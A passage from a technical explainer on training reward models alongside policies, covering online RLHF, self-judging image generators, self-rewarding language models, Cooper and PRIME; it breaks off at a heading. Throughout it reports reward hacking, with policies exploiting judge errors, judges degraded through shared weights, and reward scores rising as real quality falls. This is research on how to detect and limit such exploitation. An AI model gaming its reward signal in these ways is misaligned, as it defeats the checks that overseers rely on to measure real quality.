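The reward model makes each label more useful, because it can score responses and prompts the rater has not judged. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the rater's choices, which beat offline training but did much worse than online training with a reward model.

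Every pair enters the policy update in both orders. For the order (Y, Y'), the signal for response Y is

p − ½

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that the rater prefers Y to Y'. If p is 0.7, the update raises the probability of Y with a weight of 0.2. In the reverse order, p is 0.3, and the update lowers the probability of Y' with the same weight.

This signal avoids some of the problems a changing reward model can cause. If an update raises all the reward model's scores by 2 points, every p stays the same. The signal always lies between −½ and ½, so no single score can dominate the policy update. There is also no value network to become outdated, a problem Ackermann and colleagues had when they replaced their reward model.

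### The moving anchor

The policy update also includes a penalty for moving away from an anchor, which is a moving average of the policy's own parameters:

anchor ← η × anchor + (1 − η) × policy

TD3 updates its target network with the same formula, but that network supplies the critic's training targets. The anchor is a copy of the policy, and the reward model's targets come from the rater, not the anchor. The reward model has no slow copy, so the policy immediately trains on its newest scores. The anchor's effect is closer to that of TD3's delayed policy updates, or of the KL references that Ackermann and colleagues and DeepSeek moved at intervals.

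This kind of anchor limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it can get from the starting model. With η = 0.99, a policy moving at a constant rate stays 99 updates ahead of its anchor. A fixed reference would eventually hold the policy near the original responses. The online method can go without that protection more safely than offline training can, because its new labels cover the responses the policy currently produces.

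The penalty also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty, averaging over the anchor's tokens instead of the policy's. Suppose the anchor gives two tokens a 50% chance each, and the policy gives one of them 99%. The usual divergence is 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69 with this anchor. The reverse divergence is 1.61 and grows without limit as the policy's probability for the other token approaches zero. The penalty therefore discourages the loss of variety that may have trapped the policies of Wolf and colleagues.

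### Choosing which responses to compare

The full method, which Asghari and colleagues call information-directed exploration, replaces the random choice in step 2. The reward model gains an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks that share its main network and add less than 5% to its parameters. Each member combines a trainable network with a fixed random one, which helps keep the members' predictions varied where there are few labels. The rater is shown the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the ensemble.

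If all 100 ensemble members predict 50% for a pair of responses, the variance is zero, and a label would probably teach the reward model little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. When the policy had to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Coste and colleagues lowered the reward when their ensemble disagreed, whereas here disagreement determines which pairs to label.

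The full method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Online updating and better queries together produced this tenfold reduction. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that plain online and periodic training helped but did not match the full method.

The effect of uncertainty-guided queries is easier to isolate than that of online updating. The full method differs from the plain online version mainly in how it picks the pair to be labelled. It also has a slightly larger scoring network, but enlarging the network did not improve the other versions, so the full method's higher win rate is good evidence that the queries help. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had already found that such queries greatly reduced the number of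 labels needed when the language model stayed fixed, so the benefit does not depend on updating the policy online.

### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. They trained on neither amount. The projection extends curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as any run used.

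The result is very sensitive to b, which sets how quickly a method improves. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices and a 1,000-fold saving at 1 million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. The saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold if the ratio were 1.8 and about 3,500-fold if it were 2.5.

The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. Offline training may level off at a lower win rate, because its labels cover only the starting policy's responses. In that case, no number of offline labels would match the online method, and the ratio would have no meaning. The 1,000-fold figure is a guess about what would happen at a much larger scale, whereas the tenfold saving was measured in a simulation.

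### Collapse and the affirmative nudge

Without a special remedy, the online policy's win rate rose for a number of batches and then dropped sharply. Asghari and colleagues tried returning to a version of the policy from before the drop. They also tried a lower learning rate, which delayed it. Both solutions gave worse final results than adding a small positive constant ε, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal:

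p − ½ + ε

With p = 0.7 and an illustrative ε of 0.05, the better response gets a signal of 0.25 instead of 0.20, and the worse one gets −0.15 instead of −0.20. If the reward model scores the responses equally, both get 0.05.

Adding ε is the same as lowering the baseline from ½ to ½ − ε. As with PPO's baseline, this has no effect on average if the training responses are sampled from the current policy, but it has one if they come from a different distribution. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that the lower baseline then adds ordinary supervised training on the sampled responses, weighted by ε. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise interprets the effect as imitation of responses from an older version of the policy.

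The online method uses fresh responses, but they are a biased sample because the policy samples only from its five most probable tokens at each position. When responses are chosen at random, the nudge therefore raises the total probability of those five tokens on average and lowers that of the thousands of unlikely ones. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses biases the sample further.

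The nudge also weakens negative signals, which are riskier than positive ones because lowering the probability of a bad response does not determine which responses should replace it. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, developed a similar policy update and found that it needed a KL penalty to learn from negative examples but not from positive ones. In experiments in *BAPO* (2025), including more low-probability tokens with negative signals in the update lowered performance and made the policy lose variety faster.

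### Whether the moving reward model was to blame

A policy can also collapse when the reward never changes. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy that trains on responses from an older policy, using a fixed reward minus a baseline. The new policy improves and keeps a range of responses as long as the baseline is below the older policy's average reward. If the baseline reaches that average, the range suddenly shrinks, usually to a single response.

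Suppose the older policy writes a decent response with reward 0.7 half the time, a poor one with reward 0.3 45% of the time, and an excellent one with reward 1 the remaining 5%. If the baseline equals this policy's average reward of 0.535, training to convergence produces a new policy that writes only the decent response. If the baseline is 0.3, the new policy writes the decent response 85% of the time and the excellent one 15%.

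In the online method, each pair appears in both orders, so the average of p is ½. Without the nudge, the baseline is also ½, which is the point at which collapse begins in this theory. Any positive ε moves the baseline to the safe side of that point. This would explain why a small constant was enough, but the theory assumes a fixed reward and long training on one older policy's responses, whereas the online method replaces its responses at every batch. To guarantee stability, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also requires that no signal be negative, a much stricter condition that would need an ε of ½ here. A small nudge probably works only because the anchor and the fresh responses also help to stabilise training.

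The reward model also changed at every batch in the runs that the nudge stabilized, so frequent reward-model updates alone are not enough to cause a collapse. The reward model may still have contributed to the collapses, because the nudge makes the policy imitate recent responses and may have kept it where the reward model was accurate. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a fixed dataset, a lower baseline is equivalent to training against the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the data. On this account, the nudge would counteract overestimated rewards, much like taking the minimum of two critics. The effect of a lower learning rate is consistent with either a faulty policy update or exploitation of reward-model errors, since it slows both.

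Two further measurements could separate the explanations:

- **The reward model's own estimate of the win rate.** If it kept rising while the rater's win rate fell, the policy was exploiting the reward model. If both fell, the policy update was probably at fault.
- **A run without a learned reward model.** The simulated rater can supply its exact preference probability for any pair, which could replace p in the policy update. If the policy still collapsed without the nudge, neither errors nor changes in the reward model would be needed to explain it.

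Asghari and colleagues report neither. Their evidence supports the nudge as a remedy but leaves the cause open.

### Two-timescale theory

The mathematician Vivek Borkar developed a general theory in the 1990s for two learning processes that depend on each other. Its main condition is that one process's steps become vanishingly small relative to the other's. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) explains that one can then analyse the fast process as if the slow one were fixed, and the slow process as if the fast one had already converged.

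Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) applied this to actor-critic methods, with the critic as the fast process. This gives a formal basis for Murphy's advice that the critic should learn faster, so that it catches up before the actor has moved far. A longer version of the work, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives the precise condition that the sum of (β/γ)ᵈ over all steps must be finite for some positive d, where β is the actor's step size at each step and γ is the critic's. In this section, γ is not the discount factor.

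For example, β = 1/k and γ = 1/k^0.6 satisfy the condition. At step 10,000, the actor's step size is about 40 times smaller than the critic's. If the critic is linear and does not bootstrap, and further technical conditions hold, then the gradient of the policy's performance repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. This means the policy keeps returning to points where small changes would barely improve it.

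*A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) measures the cost of moving the actor too fast. If the actor's step size shrinks as 1/t^σ and the critic's as 1/t^ν, with σ larger than ν, the bound on the critic's average squared error includes a term for the actor's movement that shrinks as

1/t^(2(σ − ν))

This term, which represents critic lag, is about 0.004 after a million steps with σ = 0.6 and ν = 0.4, ignoring constants. With σ = 0.5, it is about 0.063, or 16 times larger, and becomes the largest part of the bound.

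*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) proves that a method whose actor learns faster than its critic can also converge when it stores a separate value for each state. This resembles value iteration, in which the policy always chooses the best action under the current value estimates while those estimates slowly improve.

### When labels are scarce

A critic receives a reward at every step of play, so training it more often is usually a practical way to make it learn faster. This works less well for a reward model, which can learn about new kinds of responses only as quickly as labels arrive. A higher learning rate or more passes over the same 64 choices adds no information about people's preferences. The online method gives the policy two training steps for each step of the reward model, while TD3 gives its critics two steps for each step of the policy. Which network changes faster also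 depends on the learning rates.

With few labels, the remaining options are to slow the policy or learn more from each label. Slowing the policy has drawbacks, as the runs with a lower learning rate showed. Uncertainty-guided queries let the reward model learn faster without slowing the policy, which may be one reason the full method beat plain online training.

Periodic training uses the opposite order, training the policy for a long time against a fixed reward model. The convergence proof for slow critics does not cover neural networks or learned rewards, so it offers little reassurance here. The protection comes from restarting the policy each period, as Wolf and colleagues did, so that damage from one period does not carry over to the next.

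## An image generator that judges its own output

Updating a reward model on every batch still takes a steady supply of outside labels, which a model that judges its own output doesn't need. Self-judging is especially easy for unified image models, because a single network both creates images and answers questions about them. It can compare its own image with the prompt and use the answer as a reward. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained two such models this way. The models' scores for their own images rose while independent measures of those images fell. Some of the decline came from the policy exploiting the judge's errors, and the rest came from changes to the judge itself, which used the same weights as the policy.

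### One network in two roles

The main model, Scale-RAE, joins a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to an image-generating network with 2.4 billion. It turns random noise step by step into a latent, a compressed numerical representation of an image, and a decoder converts the latent into pixels. The language model can process the latent directly. Chen and Pan had it judge whether the latent matched the prompt and used its raw score for the answer "Yes" as the reward. This method, called the semantic judge, takes little compute because the latent doesn't have to be decoded into pixels.

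Training used GRPO for 2,000 steps, with 12 images for each prompt. The update treats the reward as a fixed number, so no gradient pushes the judge towards higher scores. But the update changes weights in the language model, and the judge may use those same weights.

The experiment varied two things independently. One was whether the judge used the original weights (frozen) or the weights being trained (shared). Training updated the same set of weights in both cases, so only the source of the reward differed. If images get worse under a frozen judge, the policy must be exploiting errors the judge had from the start. Any further damage under a shared judge points to rewriting, where training changes the judge itself.

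The other choice was between the semantic judge and a denoising judge, which adds noise to a finished latent and scores how well the model removes it. This score measures the model's confidence in its image, not whether the image fits the prompt. If all self-supplied rewards caused the same damage, the denoising judge would cause it too.

Chen and Pan measured the results with GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt describes, and DPG-Bench, which breaks each prompt into many small checks. They also used a panel of three frozen scorers, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, which other researchers had developed to predict human preferences. The table compares the trained models with the starting model, over five runs each.

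| Judge | Weights | Change in GenEval, in points | Variety of images (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The 7.6-point fall is clear evidence of exploitation, because the frozen judge never changed. The denoising judge cut the variety of the model's images by about 40% but barely changed how well they matched the prompts.

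The semantic judges' images still looked good, but in one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck had become a van. Three raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. Excluding undecided answers, the raters judged the starting model's image more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-judge model and 74% with the shared-judge model. They showed no clear preference on visual quality.

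The images also stayed within the range the starting model typically produces, which limits what a KL penalty can do. Chen and Pan tried seven settings, from no penalty to a strong one, with five runs each. None of the 35 runs combined substantial learning with an acceptable panel score. However, every run used the shared judge, so the sweep does not show how well a KL penalty would limit exploitation of a frozen judge.

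### How training rewrites the judge

GenEval scores fell only 1.8 points more with the shared judge than with the frozen one, which is weak evidence of rewriting. The difference is clearer in a second measure, for which Chen and Pan subtracted the change in the panel's score from the rise in the judge's score in each run, both in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. This gap was between 1.9 and 3.0 with a frozen judge and between 4.9 and 6.5 with a shared one. If the two kinds of judge were equivalent, the chance that all five shared runs would have the five largest gaps would be 1 in 252.

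Even this does not prove that the shared judge got worse. The judge might have started scoring every image higher, which would widen the gap without changing how it ranks them. GRPO compares images only within a group, so such a change would not affect the policy.

Chen and Pan therefore prepared 300 test cases before training, each with a prompt, a latent that matched it and one that did not. They measured accuracy by the AUC, here the probability that the judge scores a matching latent above a non-matching one. Guessing gives 0.5. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812. The shared judge fell to a median of 0.630, with all five runs ending between 0.610 and 0.669. It did worst on near misses, at 0.585. The raters likewise found that the trained models' mistakes mostly concerned actions, positions and settings, and rarely the objects.

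This is good evidence of rewriting, though its share of the total damage depends on the measure. The frozen judge alone accounted for about 80% of the fall in GenEval, but in a separate set of runs it accounted for about half of the fall in the panel's score.

### A frozen judge goes out of date

Freezing the judge keeps its answers on the 300 test cases constant, but the policy generates other images as it trains. Chen and Pan found that, on images from the current policy, the rank correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. This looks like a very clear case of critic lag, because only the images changed.

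Selection may explain some of the fall, though. Suppose a judge's score is an image's true quality plus an independent error with the same variance. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71 over all images, but only 0.36 among the top sixteenth by score. Training a policy to raise the score has a similar effect, because the policy increasingly produces high-scoring images. The correlation could therefore drop even if the judge were no less accurate on the new images. Whether the cause is selection or a less accurate judge, the reward is a weaker guide to which image is better, so the policy learns less from it.

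### Refreshing the judge with its own labels

The obvious way to fix an outdated judge is to retrain it on current images. Chen and Pan tested whether the judge could label those images itself. In each of three runs, they trained the policy for five consecutive rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they had the judge label images from the current policy, retrained it on those labels and froze it again.

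Each refresh raised the correlation with the panel for a while, but it declined again as the policy continued to train. The peak fell with each refresh, from 0.50 after the first to 0.19 after the fourth.

Self-labels contain no outside information, so it is surprising that they helped at all. Training on them may have made the judge more consistent on unfamiliar images. Chen and Pan did not repeat the rounds with the panel's labels, so the weakening could also be due to how far the policy had moved by then. Wolf and colleagues used labels from a gold model and saw overoptimisation shrink over four rounds, but they restarted the policy each time.

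Self-refresh is a form of bootstrapping because the judge produces its own training targets. But the judge's agreement with outside scorers faded, whereas the deadly triad can make value estimates grow without bound. A self-label only repeats the judge's current output. It can entrench a wrong ranking, but it includes no estimate of a later state's value that could push the next target higher.

The shared judge's errors affect which images the policy learns to make, and this learning changes the judge because the two share weights. The judge does not bootstrap in the sense above, because it has no training targets.

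### A locked judge and a few outside scores

Chen and Pan tried four sources for the judge's weights. One was a moving average of the shared weights, the same technique TD3 uses for its target networks.

| Weights the judge uses | Loss of AUC | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|
| Current shared weights | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Moving average of the shared weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Shared weights, locked after 250 steps | 0.056 | −0.54 |
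| Original weights | 0 | −0.58 |

The moving average slowed the rewriting but did not stop it. The average decays by 1% per step, so half of any change in the weights reaches the judge within about 69 steps, and training lasted 2,000 steps. Locking the judge's weights after a short warm-up worked much better. The warm-up was meant to let the judge follow the policy's early changes, but the result was hardly better than with the original weights.

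Neither a locked nor a frozen judge prevented exploitation, so the full method adds outside scores for a small share of the images:

1. After 250 steps, it locks a copy of the judge. From then on, the locked judge scores each latent at four levels of added noise, and the reward is the sum. An image then has to match the prompt in several noisy versions as well as in its final form.
2. It also scores each image with the current shared weights. A large gap between the two scores suggests that training has shifted the shared judge.
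3. When the recent gaps are large, it decodes three of the 12 images, choosing those that the shared judge overrates most relative to the locked one. The panel's scores replace the judge's for these images.
4. It uses the differences between the panel's scores and the locked judge's to correct the rewards of the other images.

Scoring one image in 16 requires the third step about once every four training steps. The table shows results for Scale-RAE and Show-o2, a smaller model with a different design. The times are for Scale-RAE.

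| Source of the reward | Images scored from outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | 0.495 | 0.730 | – |
| Locked judge | None | 0.449 | 0.694 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge and panel | 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 0.755 | 2.64 |
| The same, with four noise levels | 1 in 16 | 0.585 | 0.780 | 2.88 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 0.602 | 0.792 | 2.91 |
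| Panel | All | 0.515 | 0.743 | 7.43 |
| Separate vision-language model | All | 0.560 | 0.768 | 10.38 |

The seven versions rank in the same order on DPG-Bench for both models. Neither benchmark supplied rewards, so these gains are better evidence than a rise in the panel's own score would be. The raters also preferred the full method's images to those from the separate vision-language model in 61% of decided comparisons.

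Most of the improvement over the locked judge came from adding the outside scores, which raised GenEval by 9.5 points on Scale-RAE. The four noise levels added 4.1 points. They might also help without the outside scores, but Chen and Pan report no run that tests this.

Using the panel for every image gave worse results than using it for one in 16. With the panel scoring every image, its score rose by 1.39, compared with 0.34 in the full method, but the GenEval score was much lower. The panel consists of learned models, which a policy can also overoptimise. Keeping the scorers separate prevents training from changing them, but the policy can still exploit their errors.

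### Language models that reward themselves

The same idea had looked promising in text. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded them out of five. DPO then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, and its grading improved too.

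Those gains came from only two rounds of self-labelled training. Another company's model, Claude 2, also compared saved versions within each round so that training could stop early. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple form of self-reward, in which a model's reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that response. If the model starts with 60% on one answer and 40% on another, and each round fully optimises this reward with a KL coefficient of 1 relative to the previous round's model, the favoured answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The log odds double every round, growing exponentially like a diverging critic's estimates, but the probability cannot exceed 100%. The model becomes certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start, even if that answer is wrong.

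Experiments on mathematics follow this pattern. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. At first it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning only delayed this, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, training changed whether its answer was correct on only three. On the rest, it just became more confident. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, likewise found that self-rewarding models over-reward confident mistakes, and proposed combining rewards from several different models.

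Two conditions prevented the collapse. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable over 600 steps, probably because the model changed much less overall. Self-judging also worked when checking was easy, as in a puzzle where the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and then checked its own arithmetic. Its checks became less accurate around step 200 but recovered, and its solutions kept improving.

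Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest parallel to the image experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They used Llama 3.1 8B both to answer safety questions and to judge the answers, with GPT-5 as the outside standard. The judge initially agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers, and three rounds of training raised answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. When they flipped some of the judge's correct labels, lowering initial agreement to 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points.

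They then repeated the second experiment with a frozen judge. After an identical first update, quality fell by another 12.8 points with the shared judge but by only 0.1 with the frozen one. Almost all the damage came from changes to the judge, whereas the image model got considerably worse even with a frozen judge. The difference may come from the kind of error and the length of training. Randomly flipped labels give the policy no consistent mistake to exploit, and three rounds leave little time to find one, but the image model's judge had blind spots and the policy had 2,000 steps to find them.

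### Why some self-labelled updates help

A reward model can also improve by training on labels it produces itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report this in *The Flip Side of RLHF* for a method called SAVE, which starts with a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data. SAVE adds a small output that predicts the average score for each prompt. During policy training, responses that score clearly above this average become positive examples, and those clearly below become negative ones. The method discards close cases, especially early in training.

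The table shows the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy writing the responses.

| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Self-labels, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.1% |
| Self-labels, split at the group's own average | 68.6% |
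| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

The gain is small. With two other policy-training algorithms, SAVE reached 76.8% and 76.5%, hardly more than further training on existing data did. Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs.

Several differences could explain why SAVE avoided the image model's decline. Its reward model has its own weights, so policy training cannot change it as a side effect. Separate weights are not enough, though, since the version that split responses at the group's average also had them and lost more than seven points. Splitting at the group's average puts some responses below the threshold even when all of them are good. SAVE splits at a predicted average, which can be lower than every score in the group. In one case, two differently worded correct answers scored 7.5 and 7.7 and the prediction was 5.4, so both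 counted as positive. Pairing the highest and lowest scores would have trained the reward model to rate one correct answer below the other.

The starting point probably also matters. The reward model had learned from many preference labels before it began to label its own data, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that self-training helps only if the judge is accurate enough at the start. SAVE also changes the reward model very little. The reward model's learning rate is a twentieth of the policy's, and training stops after 320 steps, when many of the self-rewarding runs on mathematics would still have shown no obvious problems. But the low learning rate is probably not the main reason, because raising it tenfold in tests with a 3-billion-parameter policy lowered the average accuracy only from 76.7% to 76.4%, still above the original 76.0%.

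Keeping the reward model fixed is also risky. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a system that writes its own search questions, answers them and grades the answers. The policy exploited the grader when the grader was not trained, and retraining the grader on the system's own data substantially reduced this exploitation.

The studies also measure different things. SAVE's six benchmarks contain fixed responses. Chen and Pan's frozen judge would have kept the same score on any such test while its agreement with the panel on current images fell to 0.18, so the policies trained with SAVE are more informative than its benchmark scores. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, a policy trained on the original reward model won 51.7% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-5.2. Training the policy and reward model together raised this to 53.3%, and a new policy trained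 on the improved reward model reached 54.2%. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, new agents trained on finished reward models did no better than the original agents, and sometimes much worse.

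## Reward models trained alongside the policy with an outside check

For mathematics and code, a program can check every batch by comparing answers with a reference or running tests, which supplies the outside information that self-labels lack. This makes co-training practical, because the reward model and the policy can learn in the same run from labels that neither can alter. In direct comparisons, updated reward models have done better than frozen ones. It is less certain that co-training beats simply using the program's result as the reward.

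### How Cooper trains both models

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model alongside language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The outside check was Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. On a benchmark of 549 correct and 549 incorrect responses, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 (about 96%) were correct. It also rejected 204 of the correct responses, typically because it could not extract an answer from an unusual format.

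The reward model, VerifyRM, is more flexible about format. It takes the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs the probability that the response is correct. It classified 89.42% of the benchmark correctly, compared with 79.93% for Math-Verify. Five ordinary reward models, which do not receive the reference answer, scored between 47% and 53%, close to chance.

Each training step works as follows:

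1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and VerifyRM scores them.
2. GRPO updates the policy on these scores.
3. Math-Verify looks for correct responses among the 16, and Cooper picks one of them at random.
4. Another language model, a copy of the untrained policy, rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer. Math-Verify checks the result, and the model tries again if the answer is still right.
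5. VerifyRM trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating the correct response as preferred.

If Math-Verify accepts none of the 16 responses, VerifyRM learns nothing from that question.

Suppose the chosen response ends with 3 × 4 = 12, the rewritten one ends with 3 × 4 = 14, and the two are otherwise nearly the same. VerifyRM can then tell them apart only by checking the answer.

VerifyRM does not bootstrap, because it does not use its own scores to label its training pairs. R2M's reward model, by contrast, selects its own training pairs.

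One of the labels' two remaining weaknesses is that Math-Verify's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances. On the benchmark, 28% of the responses it rejected were correct. If the rewriting model keeps the right answer but garbles the format, the pair trains VerifyRM to mark down a correct response. This probably happens far less than 28% of the time, because the rewriting model is instructed to change the answer.

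The other weakness is that the negative examples are not the policy's own mistakes. If the policy produces a kind of wrong answer that VerifyRM scores highly, that answer never becomes a negative example. Cooper can correct the scoring error only indirectly, by making VerifyRM rely more on the final answer.

### Cooper compared with a rule and a frozen reward model

Hong and colleagues trained each policy on 10,000 problems for ten passes, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

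| Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | Olympiad-Bench | Math Odyssey | Average as printed | Average of the five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 | 54.93 | 54.57 |
| Math-Verify | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 | 57.48 | 57.48 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 | 38.91 | 29.17 |
| Cooper | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 | 58.02 | 58.02 |

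If the individual scores are right, the printed average for the frozen reward model is wrong, and accuracy fell by about 25 points, not the 16 that the paper reports. The collapse is not in doubt, since Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy also fell from 38.50% to 24.80% with a frozen VerifyRM. On Qwen, the frozen model's reward rose to nearly 1 around step 120 as accuracy on MATH500 dropped. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

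Cooper's lead over Math-Verify is much smaller, at 0.54 points on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama. With each model, Cooper did slightly worse than the rule on one of the five benchmarks. Hong and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each problem, which reduces noise in the test but not the variation between training runs. They also rounded VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1, the scores the rule gives. This version still averaged higher than the rule, at 57.86%, but did worse on MATH500. The results are good evidence that Cooper avoids the collapse, but only weak evidence that it beats the rule.

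They also don't show why Cooper avoids the collapse. VerifyRM originally trained on single responses labelled right or wrong, whereas Cooper trains it on matched pairs that differ mainly in the answer. Training on such pairs might have made VerifyRM harder to exploit even if they had all come from the starting policy. Training VerifyRM on matched pairs in advance and then freezing it would test this. Other useful controls would be a frozen VerifyRM with a stronger KL penalty and a more accurate frozen judge. One candidate for the judge is Qwen3-4B, a language model that helped label VerifyRM's training data and classified 94% of the benchmark correctly.

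VerifyRM's accuracy on the benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout co-training. This suggests that training on only the newest pairs did not make it forget earlier learning, but it does not show that VerifyRM stayed accurate on the policy's responses as they changed, because the benchmark's responses are fixed.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, measured whether a reward model kept up. Their method, PRIME, trains a process reward model that scores every token, although its labels cover only complete answers. The reward model is itself a language model, and its reward for a token is

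r = β log[ φ(token) / π₀(token) ], with β = 0.05

where φ is the probability the reward model gives the token and π₀ is the probability under the starting policy. Adding up the rewards for a whole response and applying σ gives the predicted chance that its answer is correct. The reward model starts as a copy of the starting policy, so at first every reward is 0 and every prediction is 50%. If training makes a token three times as probable under φ as under π₀, its reward becomes 0.055.

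At each step in PRIME, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems. A rule grades the mathematics and test cases grade the code. The reward model trains on these grades, and the policy learns from both the grades and the token rewards. In Cooper, the policy learns only from the reward model's score. PRIME's reward model has twice the policy's learning rate, in keeping with the old advice that a critic should learn faster than its actor.

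Cui and colleagues ran PRIME with a reward model trained on 500,000 responses from other language models. In one run they froze it, and in another they kept updating it. They paired correct and incorrect answers from the current policy and checked how often the reward model scored the correct one higher. The frozen model's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated model's accuracy rose. The policy also did better with the updated model.

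This is the most direct evidence of reward-model lag under co-training. Both runs started from the same reward model, and the test used answers the policy was writing at the time. Updating gave the reward model both more labels and newer ones, so the comparison does not separate the effect of quantity from the effect of recency. But a lack of labels cannot explain the frozen model's decline, because it was accurate earlier in the run with the same training.

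The reward model did not need prior training. The best results came from one that started as a copy of the policy and learned only from the policy's graded answers. Updating the reward model only after it scores each batch also seems harmless. When Cui and colleagues updated it before scoring instead, its accuracy rose but the policy's training reward hardly changed.

After 240 steps, PRIME also beat training on the grades alone, averaging 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The reported average for the grades alone is 36.9%, but the seven listed scores average 38.1%, so the lead is about 3 points rather than 4. This comparison supports token-level rewards in general but does not test whether the reward model needs updating.

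*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that adding up token-level rewards over later steps also adds up their errors, which lets the policy exploit steps with mistakenly high scores. Suppose PRIME's reward model makes every token of one response 22% too probable. Each token then gets an extra 0.01. Without discounting, that adds up to 5 points over 500 tokens, while the grade is worth at most 1. A classic critic accumulates errors in a similar way, but PRIME's reward model doesn't bootstrap, so its errors add up in the policy's reward without entering its own training targets.

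### Kimi K2's critic

Cooper and PRIME both use the reward model on problems that a program can check. With Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model released in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to extend the benefit to problems that no program can check. On creative writing and other open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 compared its own responses in pairs against written criteria, and these judgements supplied the reward.

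Moonshot AI first used preference data to train the model as a critic. During reinforcement learning, it kept training the critic on the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks, where the right verdict was known. The idea was that learning to judge mathematics and code more accurately would also make the critic better at judging essays and advice.

Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tests, including an 85.0% win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. But its performance also depended on pretraining, new data and many other training methods, so these results do not isolate the refined critic's contribution. They show that the approach can work in a very large model, but do not establish that the critic's judgement transfers from checkable tasks to open-ended ones.

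Such transfer has limits. The criteria penalise disclaimers and hedging, which Moonshot AI acknowledges may favour confident answers even where caution would be appropriate. Training the critic to judge whether an equation is solved correctly provides no signal against that preference.

### When RACE updates its rubric

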